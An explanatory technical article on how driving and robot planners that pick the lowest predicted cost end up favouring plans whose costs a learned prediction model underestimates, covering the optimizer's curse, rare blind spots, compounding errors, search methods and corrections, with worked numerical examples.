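# How Planners Exploit the Errors of Learned Prediction Models, and What It Means for Self-Driving Vehicles

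## What the planner asks of the predictor

A self-driving car commits to its next few seconds of movement before it can know how the surrounding traffic will move. In many driving systems, a predictor, a neural network trained on recorded driving, forecasts what will happen. A planner then compares possible movements by their forecast outcomes and picks the best. As a side effect of searching for the plan with the best forecast, the planner also favours plans whose forecasts are better than their real outcomes would be. The same problem occurs outside driving, and much of the evidence about it comes from simulated robots.

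Suppose the car's lane is about to end, and the next lane has a gap just long enough for the car in front of a van. The merge works only if the van's driver slows down. Otherwise it ends in a collision or a swerve. The planner runs the predictor on the merge, and the predictor forecasts that the van will brake. The merge therefore scores better than stopping at the end of the lane, and the car moves over. No step checks whether the forecast is right. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, phrase the query as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" In their similar example, a car changes lanes and the car behind has to slow down.

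### The loop in symbols

Some notation makes the loop exact:

- s is the state: the road, the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of everyone nearby.
- a is a plan: a few seconds of controls or positions for the ego vehicle, meaning the car under the system's control.
- f is the predictor, and f(s, a) is its forecast of what follows. An f that gives the whole next state from the current state and an action is a world model. The planner applies it again and again to get a longer forecast.
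- ĉ(a) is the predicted cost: how bad the plan looks when a scoring rule grades the forecast.
- c(a) is the true cost: what the same rule gives for the events that follow when the car carries out the plan.
- a* = argmin ĉ(a) is the chosen plan, the one with the lowest predicted cost.

The scoring rule is usually a weighted sum. The one in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese carmaker, has terms for forward progress, staying on drivable road, time to collision and comfort, plus penalties for hitting something or leaving the road. It is a reward to maximise, which is equivalent to a cost function with the sign reversed.

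Suppose the merge has a predicted cost of 2 and stopping has a predicted cost of 6. The planner picks the merge. If the van does not brake, the true cost might be 100. The system can measure the true cost c(a) only for the plan it carries out, and only afterwards. In a simulator, researchers can run the plan and compare the resulting cost with the predicted one. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) does this and calls the difference c(a) − ĉ(a) the model-simulator gap. A large positive gap means that the plan looked better than it was.

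A gap between predicted and true cost does not always lead to a bad decision. If the true cost had been 3 for merging and 6 for stopping, merging would still have been right. The planner exploits the predictor when it chooses a plan because the predictor underestimates its cost, not because the plan is good.

### How the predictor learns, and what happens to it afterwards

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo trained such a predictor. Waymo cut 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers into 541 million overlapping examples. Each example gives the predictor five seconds of history, from which it forecasts the next eleven seconds for eight road users. The predictor assigns a probability to each possible small displacement of each road user, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probabilities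 it assigns to the displacements that occurred.

In the notation above, training picks the f with the lowest average error over recorded pairs of s and a. Planning then holds f fixed and picks the a with the lowest ĉ(a). A kind of scene that makes up one example in a million would appear about 541 times in Waymo's data, and large errors on it would barely change the average. When the car meets that scene, only the forecast for the chosen plan matters, and the planner chose that plan for its low ĉ(a), regardless of how often anyone drove that way. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the poor record of some planners to this mismatch between training and planning.

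The training distribution is the range of situations and actions in the data and how often each occurs. Inputs unlike those in the data are out of distribution. A plan can be out of distribution even when the scene is ordinary. Thousands of drivers in the data may have passed a van, for example, but perhaps none cut in at the angle and speed the planner is considering.

Average accuracy still matters. Baniodeh and colleagues found that as they used more computation for training, their models' average error fell and the models drove better in closed-loop tests, in which the planner's actions change what happens next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that open-loop scores, which compare forecasts or trajectories with a fixed recording, cannot measure whether a system recovers from its own mistakes. These scores also cannot show whether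 a planner exploits the predictor's errors, because no vehicle drives the plan that the search found.

Most predictors attach probabilities to their forecasts, because human behaviour is uncertain, as the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes. The network that Tolstaya and colleagues built outputs a set of possible trajectories for the other driver, each with a probability and a spread around each position. Part of that spread reflects chance variation that more data would not reduce, since some drivers brake for a merging car and others don't. Model uncertainty, by contrast, comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. A common way to estimate it is to train several predictors separately, known as an ensemble, and measure how much their forecasts disagree.

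A single network's probabilities need not reflect model uncertainty at all. The predictor might give the van a 97 per cent chance of braking in a kind of scene that the recordings hardly contain. A planner that relies on that probability will merge, and if the van does not brake, the predictor will have made a large error while reporting little uncertainty.

### Three ways to search

A planner can't try every possible plan because each one contains too many numbers. In *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026), a driving plan sets the acceleration and steering rate at each of 40 steps over four seconds, for a total of 80 numbers.

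The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches by sampling. It takes the current state, the predictor, the scoring rule and a starting guess, consisting of a mean and a spread for each number in the plan. It draws a batch of random plans around the guess, computes ĉ for each, keeps the few with the lowest ĉ (the elite set), resets the mean and spread to match them, and draws again. After a fixed number of rounds, it outputs the plan with the lowest ĉ from any round. Distelzweig and colleagues run ten rounds of 24 plans, keeping six each time, from each of five starting manoeuvres, for a total of 1,200 scored plans per decision.

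CEM uses the predictor's ranking both to choose the final plan and to decide where to sample the next batch. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, tested how much the second use matters in simulated walking and running robots. After CEM drew its first batch of 256 plans, they ran all of them in the simulator and replaced the 32 that the model ranked best with the 32 that were actually best. The search then continued for three more rounds with the model unchanged. The replacement lowered the true cost of the final plan in all 12 combinations of task and training run. An early misranking therefore also steers later rounds away from good plans that the model might have scored correctly.

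Cai and colleagues distinguish two reasons a planner may choose a poor plan. Search error occurs when the planner fails to find a plan that the model would score higher than the chosen one. Ranking error occurs when the model scores worse plans above better ones. More computing time can reduce search error but not ranking error.

Gradient-based planning improves a single starting plan. It needs the same inputs as CEM, and it also requires f and the scoring rule to be differentiable, as neural networks usually are. The planner computes ĉ(a), takes its derivative with respect to every number in the plan, and shifts the plan a small step in the direction that lowers ĉ. It repeats these steps and outputs the adjusted plan. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the plan changes. *Dream-MPC* (2026) traces the idea back to 1960.

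A search that lowers predicted cost further can also improve actual reward. Cai and colleagues added short gradient steps to CEM on 52 trained models, at an equal planning budget by their accounting. On the ten models with the largest predicted improvement from these steps, the robots' actual reward rose by 67.8 points on average. On the other 42, it hardly changed (0.2 points). They are cautious about the link, though, because they tried to use predicted improvement to forecast how the gains would rank on 24 new models, and the forecast failed.

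The third procedure searches before the drive and produces a policy, a network that turns a state directly into a plan. *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains such a policy on recorded scenes. For each scene, the policy proposes a trajectory, and the training program selects a group of candidates, many of them close to it. A world model forecasts the outcome of each candidate, and a second network scores the forecasts on eight criteria, such as collisions and progress, at half-second intervals up to four seconds. The update then makes the policy more likely to choose candidates that scored above the group's average. On the road the policy doesn't compare forecasts, but it is still a planner because the search took place during training. Errors in f that earned a good score during that search have already shaped the policy's weights. The method avoids a great deal of trial and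 error in real traffic, but *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that it is sensitive to the model's accuracy and bias.

Xiaomi's engineers report that the policy trained with this procedure had a collision rate of 0.4 per cent over 1,000 test scenes, compared with 1.2 per cent for the strongest earlier policy. In one merging scene, the new policy slowed four seconds before the other vehicle reached the conflict zone, while the earlier policy braked late and hit it. But the world model generated both the training and test scenes, so the figures would not reveal an error common to both.

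### Replanning

A self-driving car seldom follows a plan to its end. It executes the first part, observes the result and plans again from the new state. Engineers call this replanning, or model predictive control. Agrawal and colleagues' planner optimises H steps and executes only the first K. Cai and colleagues' planner executes a single action before planning again.

Replanning helps because errors build up along a forecast, and a fresh observation clears them. But the observation corrects s, not f. If f makes the merge look favorable now, it will probably do so again a fraction of a second later, when the scene has barely changed. By the time the observations show that the van is not braking, the car may be halfway into the gap.

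### How driving systems combine the parts

Most existing systems that connect the two tasks predict first and plan second, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). The forecast is then f(s), which does not depend on the car's action a. The planner receives one or a few predicted futures and looks for a path through them. The forecast can be crude. Distelzweig and colleagues observe that on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from recorded drives, the strongest planners that reason about other road users still assumed that everyone keeps their current speed. Such a forecast can put the van in the wrong place, but the predicted position is the same whichever plan the car chooses. The drawback is that the car can be too cautious. If nobody in the forecast ever reacts to the car, the gap it needs never opens, and in the extreme the car stays put, which roboticists call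 the frozen-robot problem.

Ego-conditioned prediction addresses this by giving the predictor the candidate plan as an input, so the forecast of the other drivers becomes f(s, a). In 95 per cent of training examples, Tolstaya and colleagues gave their network the path that one vehicle in the recording went on to take. Having that path as an input reduced the error in forecasting other vehicles by about 10 per cent. The benefit for planning depends on the traffic. When Distelzweig and colleagues switched the conditioning off, their planner's score fell by 4.36 points out of 100 on 30 lane-change scenarios, mostly because the car made less progress. On a broader set of difficult scenarios, switching it off made practically no difference. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) had already raised a difficulty with this approach, which is that recordings contain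 only the plan that somebody drove, so there is no ground truth for how others would react to the alternatives.

INTERACT also contains a small, clear case of exploitation. To save time, it forecasts other drivers' reactions once for each starting manoeuvre and reuses that forecast while CEM refines the plan, with a penalty for straying from the manoeuvre. Without the penalty, progress on the difficult scenarios rose by 4.0 points, but the score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points, because the search found plans that scored well only against reactions forecast for a different plan.

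End-to-end systems train the whole chain, from sensor data to trajectory, for the final driving behaviour. Guan and colleagues stress that many of them keep recognisable internal parts, including forecasts. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes three uses of world models here: as simulators, as the space in which a planner searches, and as an extra training signal. How much a planner can exploit a model's errors depends on the use. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) has no driving policy and applies the argmin directly, with a planner that rolls the world model forward over candidate trajectories and selects one that should bring the car to a goal given as an image. Where forecasting future images only helps a network learn better features, no search runs over the forecasts, so there is much less to exploit.

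Companies tend to do the search before the drive. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, and a separate onboard layer that checks those trajectories. Waymo trains the driving model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and an automated critic evaluates its driving. The driving model, simulator and critic all derive from the same underlying model, so they may share errors, though Waymo also uses experience from fully autonomous driving on real roads. Its newer simulator can play out a completely new route in place of the one the recorded car took (Waymo, 2026). In China, Baidu introduced a comparable system, Apollo World, in November 2026. The Straits Times reported in *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* that the system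 can generate up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day and that Baidu already trains its robotaxis with it.

### The difference from an outside attack

Research on adversarial attacks concerns deliberate attempts to fool a network, for instance by tampering with a car's sensors or by driving another car in a way that triggers a false forecast. Some of the same mathematics applies when a planner exploits a prediction model's errors. Agrawal and colleagues note that optimising through a learned model is known to produce adversarial inputs, and in their experiments those inputs are the planner's own action sequences.

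In the merge, though, nobody has tampered with s, the scene or the car's picture of it, as an attacker would. The planner varies only a, its own plan, within the vehicle's physical limits. Securing the sensors would not help, because every reading is genuine and the van's driver is behaving normally. An attack also requires an attacker, whereas the planner repeats its search many times a minute on every trip, or has already run it millions of times in training.

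## Why choosing the lowest predicted cost favours prediction errors

A planner can exploit a predictor that has no systematic fault, even in scenes that the training data cover well. This happens when some predicted costs are too high, others are too low, and the planner chooses the lowest.

To see why, split the predicted cost of a plan into two parts:

ĉ(a) = c(a) + e(a)

Here c(a) is the true cost and e(a) is the prediction error. A negative e(a) means the plan looks better than it is, so e is the model-simulator gap with its sign reversed. The aim is a low c(a), but the planner can only compare values of c(a) + e(a), and either term can make the sum low. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) notes that the longer a search runs, the more candidates it can keep whose low score comes from the error.

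### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even when each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

The proof takes two steps. With costs in place of values, let a* be the chosen plan and let a° be the plan with the lowest true cost, which the planner does not know. Then

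ĉ(a*) − c(a*) ≤ ĉ(a°) − c(a*) ≤ ĉ(a°) − c(a°)

The first inequality holds because a* has the lowest predicted cost, and the second because a° has the lowest true cost. The right-hand side is e(a°), which averages zero because the errors do not affect which plan is truly best. The left-hand side is e(a*), so its average must be zero or negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through the same proof, adds that this average is exactly zero only if the chosen plan is always the truly best one. The proof does not require the errors to be independent of each other or to follow any particular distribution.

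*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the averages. This gives the slightly stronger result that the chosen plan's predicted cost is, on average, no higher than the true cost of the best available plan. The chosen plan's own true cost is always at least as high as the best plan's.

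### What a larger search does

Suppose every plan has a true cost of 1.0, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The plan with the lowest predicted cost is then the one with the lowest error. The probability that all N errors lie above a given level is the probability for one error raised to the power N. This probability shrinks quickly as N grows, so the lowest error tends to be further below zero when there are more plans. For ten options, Smith and Winkler put the lowest error at 1.54 standard deviations below zero on average. The chosen plan therefore has an average predicted cost of about 0.69, although its true cost is still 1.0. The average predicted cost falls to about 0.50 with 100 plans and 0.35 with 1,000.

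The optimism grows slowly with the number of plans, N. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of planners for simulated robots, shows that for errors like these it grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Going from 10 plans to 100 lowers the predicted cost by 0.19, and going from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by another 0.15.

The planner's choice does no harm in this example, because all the plans are equally good. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not necessarily a bad decision. It can lead to a bad decision when the planner compares a plan whose cost is underestimated with one whose cost is estimated correctly. Suppose the plans above are different ways of merging, and the car could instead stop at the end of its lane,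 which is the better choice, with a true cost of 0.8. The predictor estimates the cost of stopping correctly, because the recordings contain many examples of it. A planner that considers only one merge will prefer it to stopping 16 per cent of the time. With ten merges and an equally accurate predictor, at least one merge has a lower predicted cost than stopping 82 per cent of the time, and with 100 this is practically certain.

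### Rare blind spots

Normally distributed errors are a favourable case for the planner, because very large ones hardly ever occur. A learned predictor may instead be accurate on nearly all inputs and badly wrong on a few. Suppose that 999 plans in 1,000 are as before, but the remaining one leads to a collision and has a true cost of 100 and a predicted cost of 0.

A car that picked a plan at random would hit the blind spot once in 1,000 decisions, and its average true cost would be 1.1. A planner that draws 100 plans independently includes at least one blind-spot plan with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 per cent. When it does, it almost always chooses that plan, because no other has as low a predicted cost. The planner's average true cost is about 10, much higher than that of picking at random. The INTERACT planner scores 1,200 plans per decision, and that many independent draws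 would include a blind-spot plan 70 per cent of the time. The planners that Jia and colleagues studied make 9,000 evaluations per plan, and 9,000 independent draws would include one 99.99 per cent of the time.

Real searches don't sample plans independently. In CEM, if an early sample lands in a blind spot, later samples concentrate there, while a search that starts far away may never sample near it. The percentages show how strongly the number of plans affects the risk, but they do not give the risk for any actual planner.

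### How much of a good score is real

When plans do differ in true cost, a low prediction is evidence of a good plan and also of a favourable error. With one more assumption it is possible to say how much of each. Let the true costs of the candidates be normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and let the errors be normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent of the true costs. For two jointly normal quantities, the best estimate of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. The covariance of c and c + e is τ², because e is unrelated to c. The variance of c + e is τ² + σ². So

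E[c | ĉ] = μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (ĉ − μ)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the prediction towards the mean. The fraction is the share of the variation in predicted cost that comes from differences in true cost. If μ is 1.0 and both standard deviations are 0.2, the fraction is one half, and a plan with a predicted cost of 0.5 has a true cost of 0.75 on average. In the earlier example τ was zero, so the fraction was zero and the predictions carried no information about true cost.

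The share of the variation in predicted cost that is real tends to fall as a search goes on. The first batch may include plans that leave the road as well as plans that are nearly right. With τ at 0.6 and σ at 0.2, the real share is 90 per cent. Once the search has thrown out the bad plans, the true costs of the rest may vary less, with τ at only 0.1. If σ is still 0.2, the real share is 20 per cent, and error decides most of the ranking even though the predictor is the same. The fall may be smaller than this, because similar plans often have similar errors, so σ shrinks too. The real share falls only if the true costs converge faster than the errors do.

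Smith and Winkler simulated the effect with three options whose true values were evenly spaced. Their 2007 correction to the paper shows that the overestimate persists longer, as the spacing grows, than they first reported. When the options are equally good, the estimate for the chosen one is too high by 0.85 standard deviations. The overestimate falls to 0.54 with a spacing of one standard deviation, where the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time, and to 0.21 with a spacing of two, where it is chosen 92 per cent of the time.

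### Why a low average error gives no protection

How much the planner can lose follows from the way it chooses. Since a* has the lowest predicted cost,

c(a*) + e(a*) ≤ c(a°) + e(a°)

and therefore

c(a*) − c(a°) ≤ e(a°) − e(a*) ≤ 2 × max |e(a)|

The left-hand side is the regret, which is how much the true cost of the chosen plan exceeds that of the best one. The maximum is over all the plans the planner compares, and the average error does not appear in the bound. Jia and colleagues give this bound and the other results mentioned above.

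A small example nearly reaches the bound. One plan has a true cost of 1.0 and a predicted cost of 2.0, while another has a true cost of 2.9 and a predicted cost of 1.9. The planner chooses the second plan, whose true cost is 1.9 higher than the first's, even though the largest prediction error is 1. If there are 9,998 other plans, all with costs above 3 and all predicted perfectly, the average absolute error is 0.0002.

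A smaller σ limits the damage if the errors average zero, are independent of the true costs and have thin tails. Jia and colleagues prove that the expected regret is then at most 2σ√(2 ln N). Errors caused by blind spots don't meet the thin-tails condition.

Blind spots can also arise without noise or a shortage of data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs a case with unlimited noiseless data. A decision t lies between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line until t is just short of 1, then drops steeply to zero. One could think of t as how late a car brakes for a queue, where braking later saves time up to a point. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the drop starts at 0.99, the line's typical error (root mean square) is under 6 per cent of the maximum benefit. But the optimiser picks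 t = 1, where the line predicts 99.5 per cent of the maximum and the true benefit is zero. Moving the drop closer to 1 makes the typical error as small as one likes, while the error at the chosen point grows slightly.

The paper describes this example as artificial, but it also includes a more realistic simulation, based on the real problem of assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. In the simulation, no assignment could do better than a random one. Yet when the standard method was applied, using a model to choose the assignment and a model to evaluate it, the estimated gain was around 60 per cent. Evaluating policies with models is common. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that derived a policy from data and reported its benefit, 53 evaluated the policy with a model's predictions, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen it.

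Prediction errors also differ in how much they affect the planner's choice. In a navigation task in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), noise corrupted the one variable the model used to identify which of two goals was active. The planner entered a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes and ran out of time in 8, depending on whether the variable flipped when a decision was due. The total prediction error did not reflect these differences between episodes.

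### How errors add up along a plan

So far e(a) has been a single number for each plan. In a world model, this error builds up from many small ones, because the input to each step contains the errors from all earlier steps. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) gives a formula for this.

Let ε be the largest error the model makes in a single step. Let L be the largest factor by which the model can stretch a difference between two input states, known as its Lipschitz constant. If the forecast state is off by d after k steps, then

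d(k+1) ≤ L × d(k) + ε

since the model stretches the old error and adds a new one. Starting from zero, this gives after K steps

d(K) ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives this short proof, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a version for forecasts that are probability distributions.

Suppose a model misplaces the van by at most 5 cm per step over a four-second driving plan of 40 steps, and L is the most by which each step can multiply the existing error. If L is 1, the predicted final position can be off by up to 2 m. If L is 1.05, it can be off by about 6 m. If L is 0.9, earlier errors shrink and the final error stays below half a metre. These are worst cases, and typical errors are smaller. But *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that, for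 models that learn from single steps, error growth in proportion to the horizon is in general the best achievable result.

*ATLAS* (2026) states the bound for the worst candidate plan, and has to assume that ε holds for every candidate at every step. Training on recorded driving does not guarantee this assumption.

Selection makes the accumulated error worse. Suppose the scoring rule adds up a cost for each of the 40 steps, and each step's cost has an independent error with standard deviation s. In a randomly chosen plan, the errors partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of about 6s. If the planner instead picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost from 1,000 equally good ones, the total error is about −20s, more than three standard deviations below zero, because most of that plan's step errors are negative.

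Planning less far ahead therefore gives some protection. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits Jiang and colleagues (2015) with first isolating this role of the planning horizon for models trained on scarce data. But a car can't shorten its horizon much when a merge takes several seconds.

### Errors that all plans share

If the predictor expects a traffic jam ahead to clear sooner than it will, and so underestimates the cost of every plan by 0.5, the ranking of the plans stays the same and so does the planner's choice. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one option looks better than it is. If the errors always agree, the chance is 50 per cent, and the estimate for the chosen option is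 right on average. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions make the curse worse.

In practice, much of the error is harmless in this way. Jia and colleagues compared predicted and real costs for sets of action sequences taken from demonstrations. On Metaworld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, about half of the squared error was common to all the sequences for a task. In a simulated kitchen, the share was 64 per cent. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) accounts for this in its bound on regret by first subtracting the average error over the available actions.

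Shared errors can also be mistaken for exploitation. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted reward exceeded the reward it received, by about 2 units at the shortest horizon. The paper attributes the excess to the way the value estimate was trained. It found no evidence that its gradient-based planner with added sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did. Detecting exploitation therefore requires comparing the error of the chosen plan with the errors of plans that the search did not choose.

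An error that shifts every plan's predicted cost equally still affects any rule that compares that cost with a fixed limit, such as a rule to brake hard if no plan scores below it. A mistake in the traffic forecast can also be the same for every plan but change their predicted costs by different amounts. If the predictor puts the van ten metres too far back whatever the car does, merging looks much safer than it is, while the predicted cost of stopping hardly changes.

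### What a Bayesian correction can do

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the predicted costs before comparing them, as the shrinkage formula does. The planner starts with a prior, which is the distribution of true costs it assumes before seeing any predictions, and an error model, which describes how predictions scatter around the true costs. It replaces each predicted cost with the expected true cost given all the predictions, then picks the option with the lowest. If the prior and the error model are both correct, this removes the bias, because the corrected estimates already account for all the predictions and choosing among them adds no further optimism.

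If the same μ, τ and σ apply to every plan, the correction moves all the predictions toward μ by the same fraction, so the planner gets a more accurate estimate but makes the same choice. The choice can change when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose μ is 1.0 and τ is 0.2. A plan with a predicted cost of 0.5 and an error standard deviation of 0.6 has an expected true cost of 0.95. A plan with a predicted cost of 0.7 and an error standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected true cost of 0.76, so the planner should choose it.

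The correction depends on knowing how much the true costs and the prediction errors vary, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, questions where those distributions would come from. Suppose the true costs vary by 0.1 and the errors by 0.2, but the planner assumes that true costs vary by 0.4. It will correct a prediction of 0.5 to only 0.6, when the right answer is 0.9. Overcorrection also happens. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* tested shrinkage on simulated medical trials that pick the most promising of several treatments. Shrinkage worked very well when the treatments were equally effective, but when their effects differed widely, the shrunken estimates were more biased than the raw ones.

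For a car, a wrong error model is probably the greater danger. In the blind-spot example, where the true cost is 100, the formula with both standard deviations at 0.2 would raise the predicted cost from 0 to only 0.5.

Another remedy is to choose the plan with one set of predictions and estimate its cost with a second, independent set. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that this removes the bias as long as the second set is unbiased. But two predictors trained on the same kind of recordings may well make the same errors. In the straight-line example of Bastani and colleagues, a model fitted to fresh data would be the same line, so it would repeat the estimate that led to the bad choice.

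### The argument against measurements

Jia and colleagues tested the basic prediction directly. For each of 168 Metaworld tasks, they took 30 action sequences from demonstrations, ran them all in the simulator, and then had each of two world models choose the best from random subsets of different sizes. With a single sequence, 45 per cent of tasks succeeded. With all 30, at least one sequence worked in 95 per cent of tasks, and choosing by the real outcome would have solved 80 per cent. When the models chose, success peaked at about 55 per cent with 5 to 12 sequences and fell back to 50 and 52 per cent with 30. For one of the models, the predicted cost of the chosen sequence fell by 0.27 as the number of sequences grew, while its real cost fell by 0.14. In the third of tasks where that model ranked the sequences worst, success dropped from 42 to 32 per cent.

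Choosing among more candidate plans did not always make results worse. In PushT, a task of pushing a block into place, a planner using one model chose among 900 candidates and solved 69 per cent of tasks, close to the 73 per cent in which at least one candidate worked. The model's errors were small compared with the differences between good and bad plans, and in that case the theory predicts that a larger search should help.

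The candidates in these tests were fixed before the model scored them. Most of the formulas for the size of the effect also assume this, but CEM chooses its candidates as it searches. Jia and colleagues found that on Metaworld one model overestimated the cost of the demonstration sequence nearest to the task by a median of 0.23. For the sequence with the lowest predicted cost out of 100, the overestimate was 0.14. For the plan CEM found by searching, the model underestimated the cost by 0.29. CEM had compared many more plans, but it had also moved away from the demonstrations, toward plans on which the model's errors were larger.

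*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tries to separate these two causes in simulated robots whose planner maximises a learned score. On some tasks, searching harder lowered both the true return and the learned score of what the robot actually did. The paper interprets this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every replanning, with each new plan turning out worse than it looked when chosen. On a drawer task, the true return fell while the learned score of the executed behaviour rose sharply, which suggests that the search had led the robot into states whose learned scores were too high.

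## How a search reaches unfamiliar inputs, and why networks stay confident there

A predictor's errors tend to grow with distance from its training data, and the largest errors include the largest underestimates of cost. A search that keeps lowering ĉ therefore often ends up at unfamiliar plans whose costs are badly underestimated, as CEM did on the robot-arm tasks, even though it isn't designed to look for them. The predictor's confidence on these plans is often high, which makes the errors more dangerous.

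### Following the derivative

Gradient-based planning leaves the training distribution by making many small changes at once. The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who studied image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a model whose output is a weighted sum of n inputs, and allow each input to change by at most ε. The output rises most if every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε. If the weights have an average size of m, the total rise is

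ε × m × n

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are similar in size, the combined effect of random changes is typically about ε × m × √n, so the aligned change has an effect √n times as large. That is about 9 times for the 80 numbers in an INTERACT plan, and about 700 times for a colour image of 512 by 320 pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same method works on neural networks because common designs, though not weighted sums, behave linearly enough. They changed every pixel in pictures of handwritten digits by a quarter of the full brightness range, raising or lowering it according to the sign of the derivative. People can still read the altered digits, but one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

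*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the explanation, having found that networks are unusually non-linear along exactly these directions. Small contributions can still add up without linearity. Suppose each of the 80 numbers in a plan adds its own error to ĉ, anywhere between −0.01 and +0.01. In a plan chosen without regard to the errors, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.05 in either direction. A search that sets every number to the value with the most negative error gets a total of −0.8. Real errors don't separate this neatly among the numbers, but in the earlier merging example an error of just over −0.2 was enough to make a merge look better than stopping.

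Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, call planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". They trained a network on data from a simulated chemical reactor run by a conventional controller, then used gradient-based planning to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol/h. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. The reactor did not behave as the network had predicted, and its pressure exceeded the 300 kPa limit.

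The same team compared search methods on simulated robots. On a cart balancing a pole, which has few controls, neither CEM nor gradient-based planning noticeably exploited the model. On a running robot with more controls, gradient-based planning failed completely and drove the simulator into unstable states. CEM, using the same models, earned an average total reward of about 11,000. These results fit the argument about dimensions, although the cart's model was also very accurate after only a few episodes. Boney and colleagues add that replanning can make exploitation worse, because each new search starts from the previous solution and so gives the optimiser more steps in total to find the model's errors.

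### Blocking part of the derivative

In a world model, the optimiser can also exploit the state inputs. The forecast for the tenth step takes the forecast for the ninth as input, so the derivative of the final outcome with respect to the first action passes through the state input of every later step. When the states are images or long lists of features, they contain far more numbers than the actions do.

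Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) observed this directly while developing GRASP, the planner they present in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*. GRASP treats future states as free variables alongside the actions, and adjusts both until each state matches the model's forecast from the one before. They found that a tiny change to a state far from the goal could make the model forecast arrival at the goal in one step, with no action.

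GRASP therefore blocks the derivative through the state inputs. The model uses each state's value as an input, but the optimiser ignores how changing that input would change the forecast. The optimiser still adjusts the actions through the model, and it moves each state toward the model's forecast from the previous state. But Psenka and colleagues prove that no loss function can ignore these derivatives and still guarantee that its minima are plans consistent with the model. To compensate, GRASP pulls each one-step forecast toward the goal, adds random noise to the states, and after every 100 rounds takes some ordinary gradient steps through the full forecast.

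On the block-pushing task PushT, with plans of 40 steps, GRASP succeeded 59.0 per cent of the time. With the derivative unblocked, success fell to 46.6 per cent, and without the ordinary gradient steps it fell to 1.6 per cent. CEM did slightly better at this length (61.4 per cent) but took about four times as long. At 80 steps, GRASP succeeded 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent for ordinary gradient-based planning and 2.8 per cent for CEM. Success here means reaching the goal according to the learned model, so these figures don't measure whether the plans would work outside it.

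### Refitting around the best samples

CEM uses no derivatives, but repeated refitting has a similar effect. The first batch of plans lies around the starting guess, which may well resemble recorded driving. If the plans with the lowest ĉ lie mostly on one side of that guess, the mean moves to that side. The next batch includes plans that the first was very unlikely to contain, and the model ranks these too, even if the recordings contain nothing like them.

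Suppose, as an idealised case, that ĉ falls steadily in one direction and all 80 numbers in the plan matter equally. Each round draws a large batch of plans, keeps the best quarter, and refits the mean and spread of each number separately. The mean moves about 1.27 standard deviations per round, and the spread hardly narrows because each number accounts for only an eightieth of the variation in ĉ. After ten rounds the mean has moved about 12 of the original standard deviations, whereas the best of 1,000 plans drawn from the starting guess would be only about 3.2 away in that direction.

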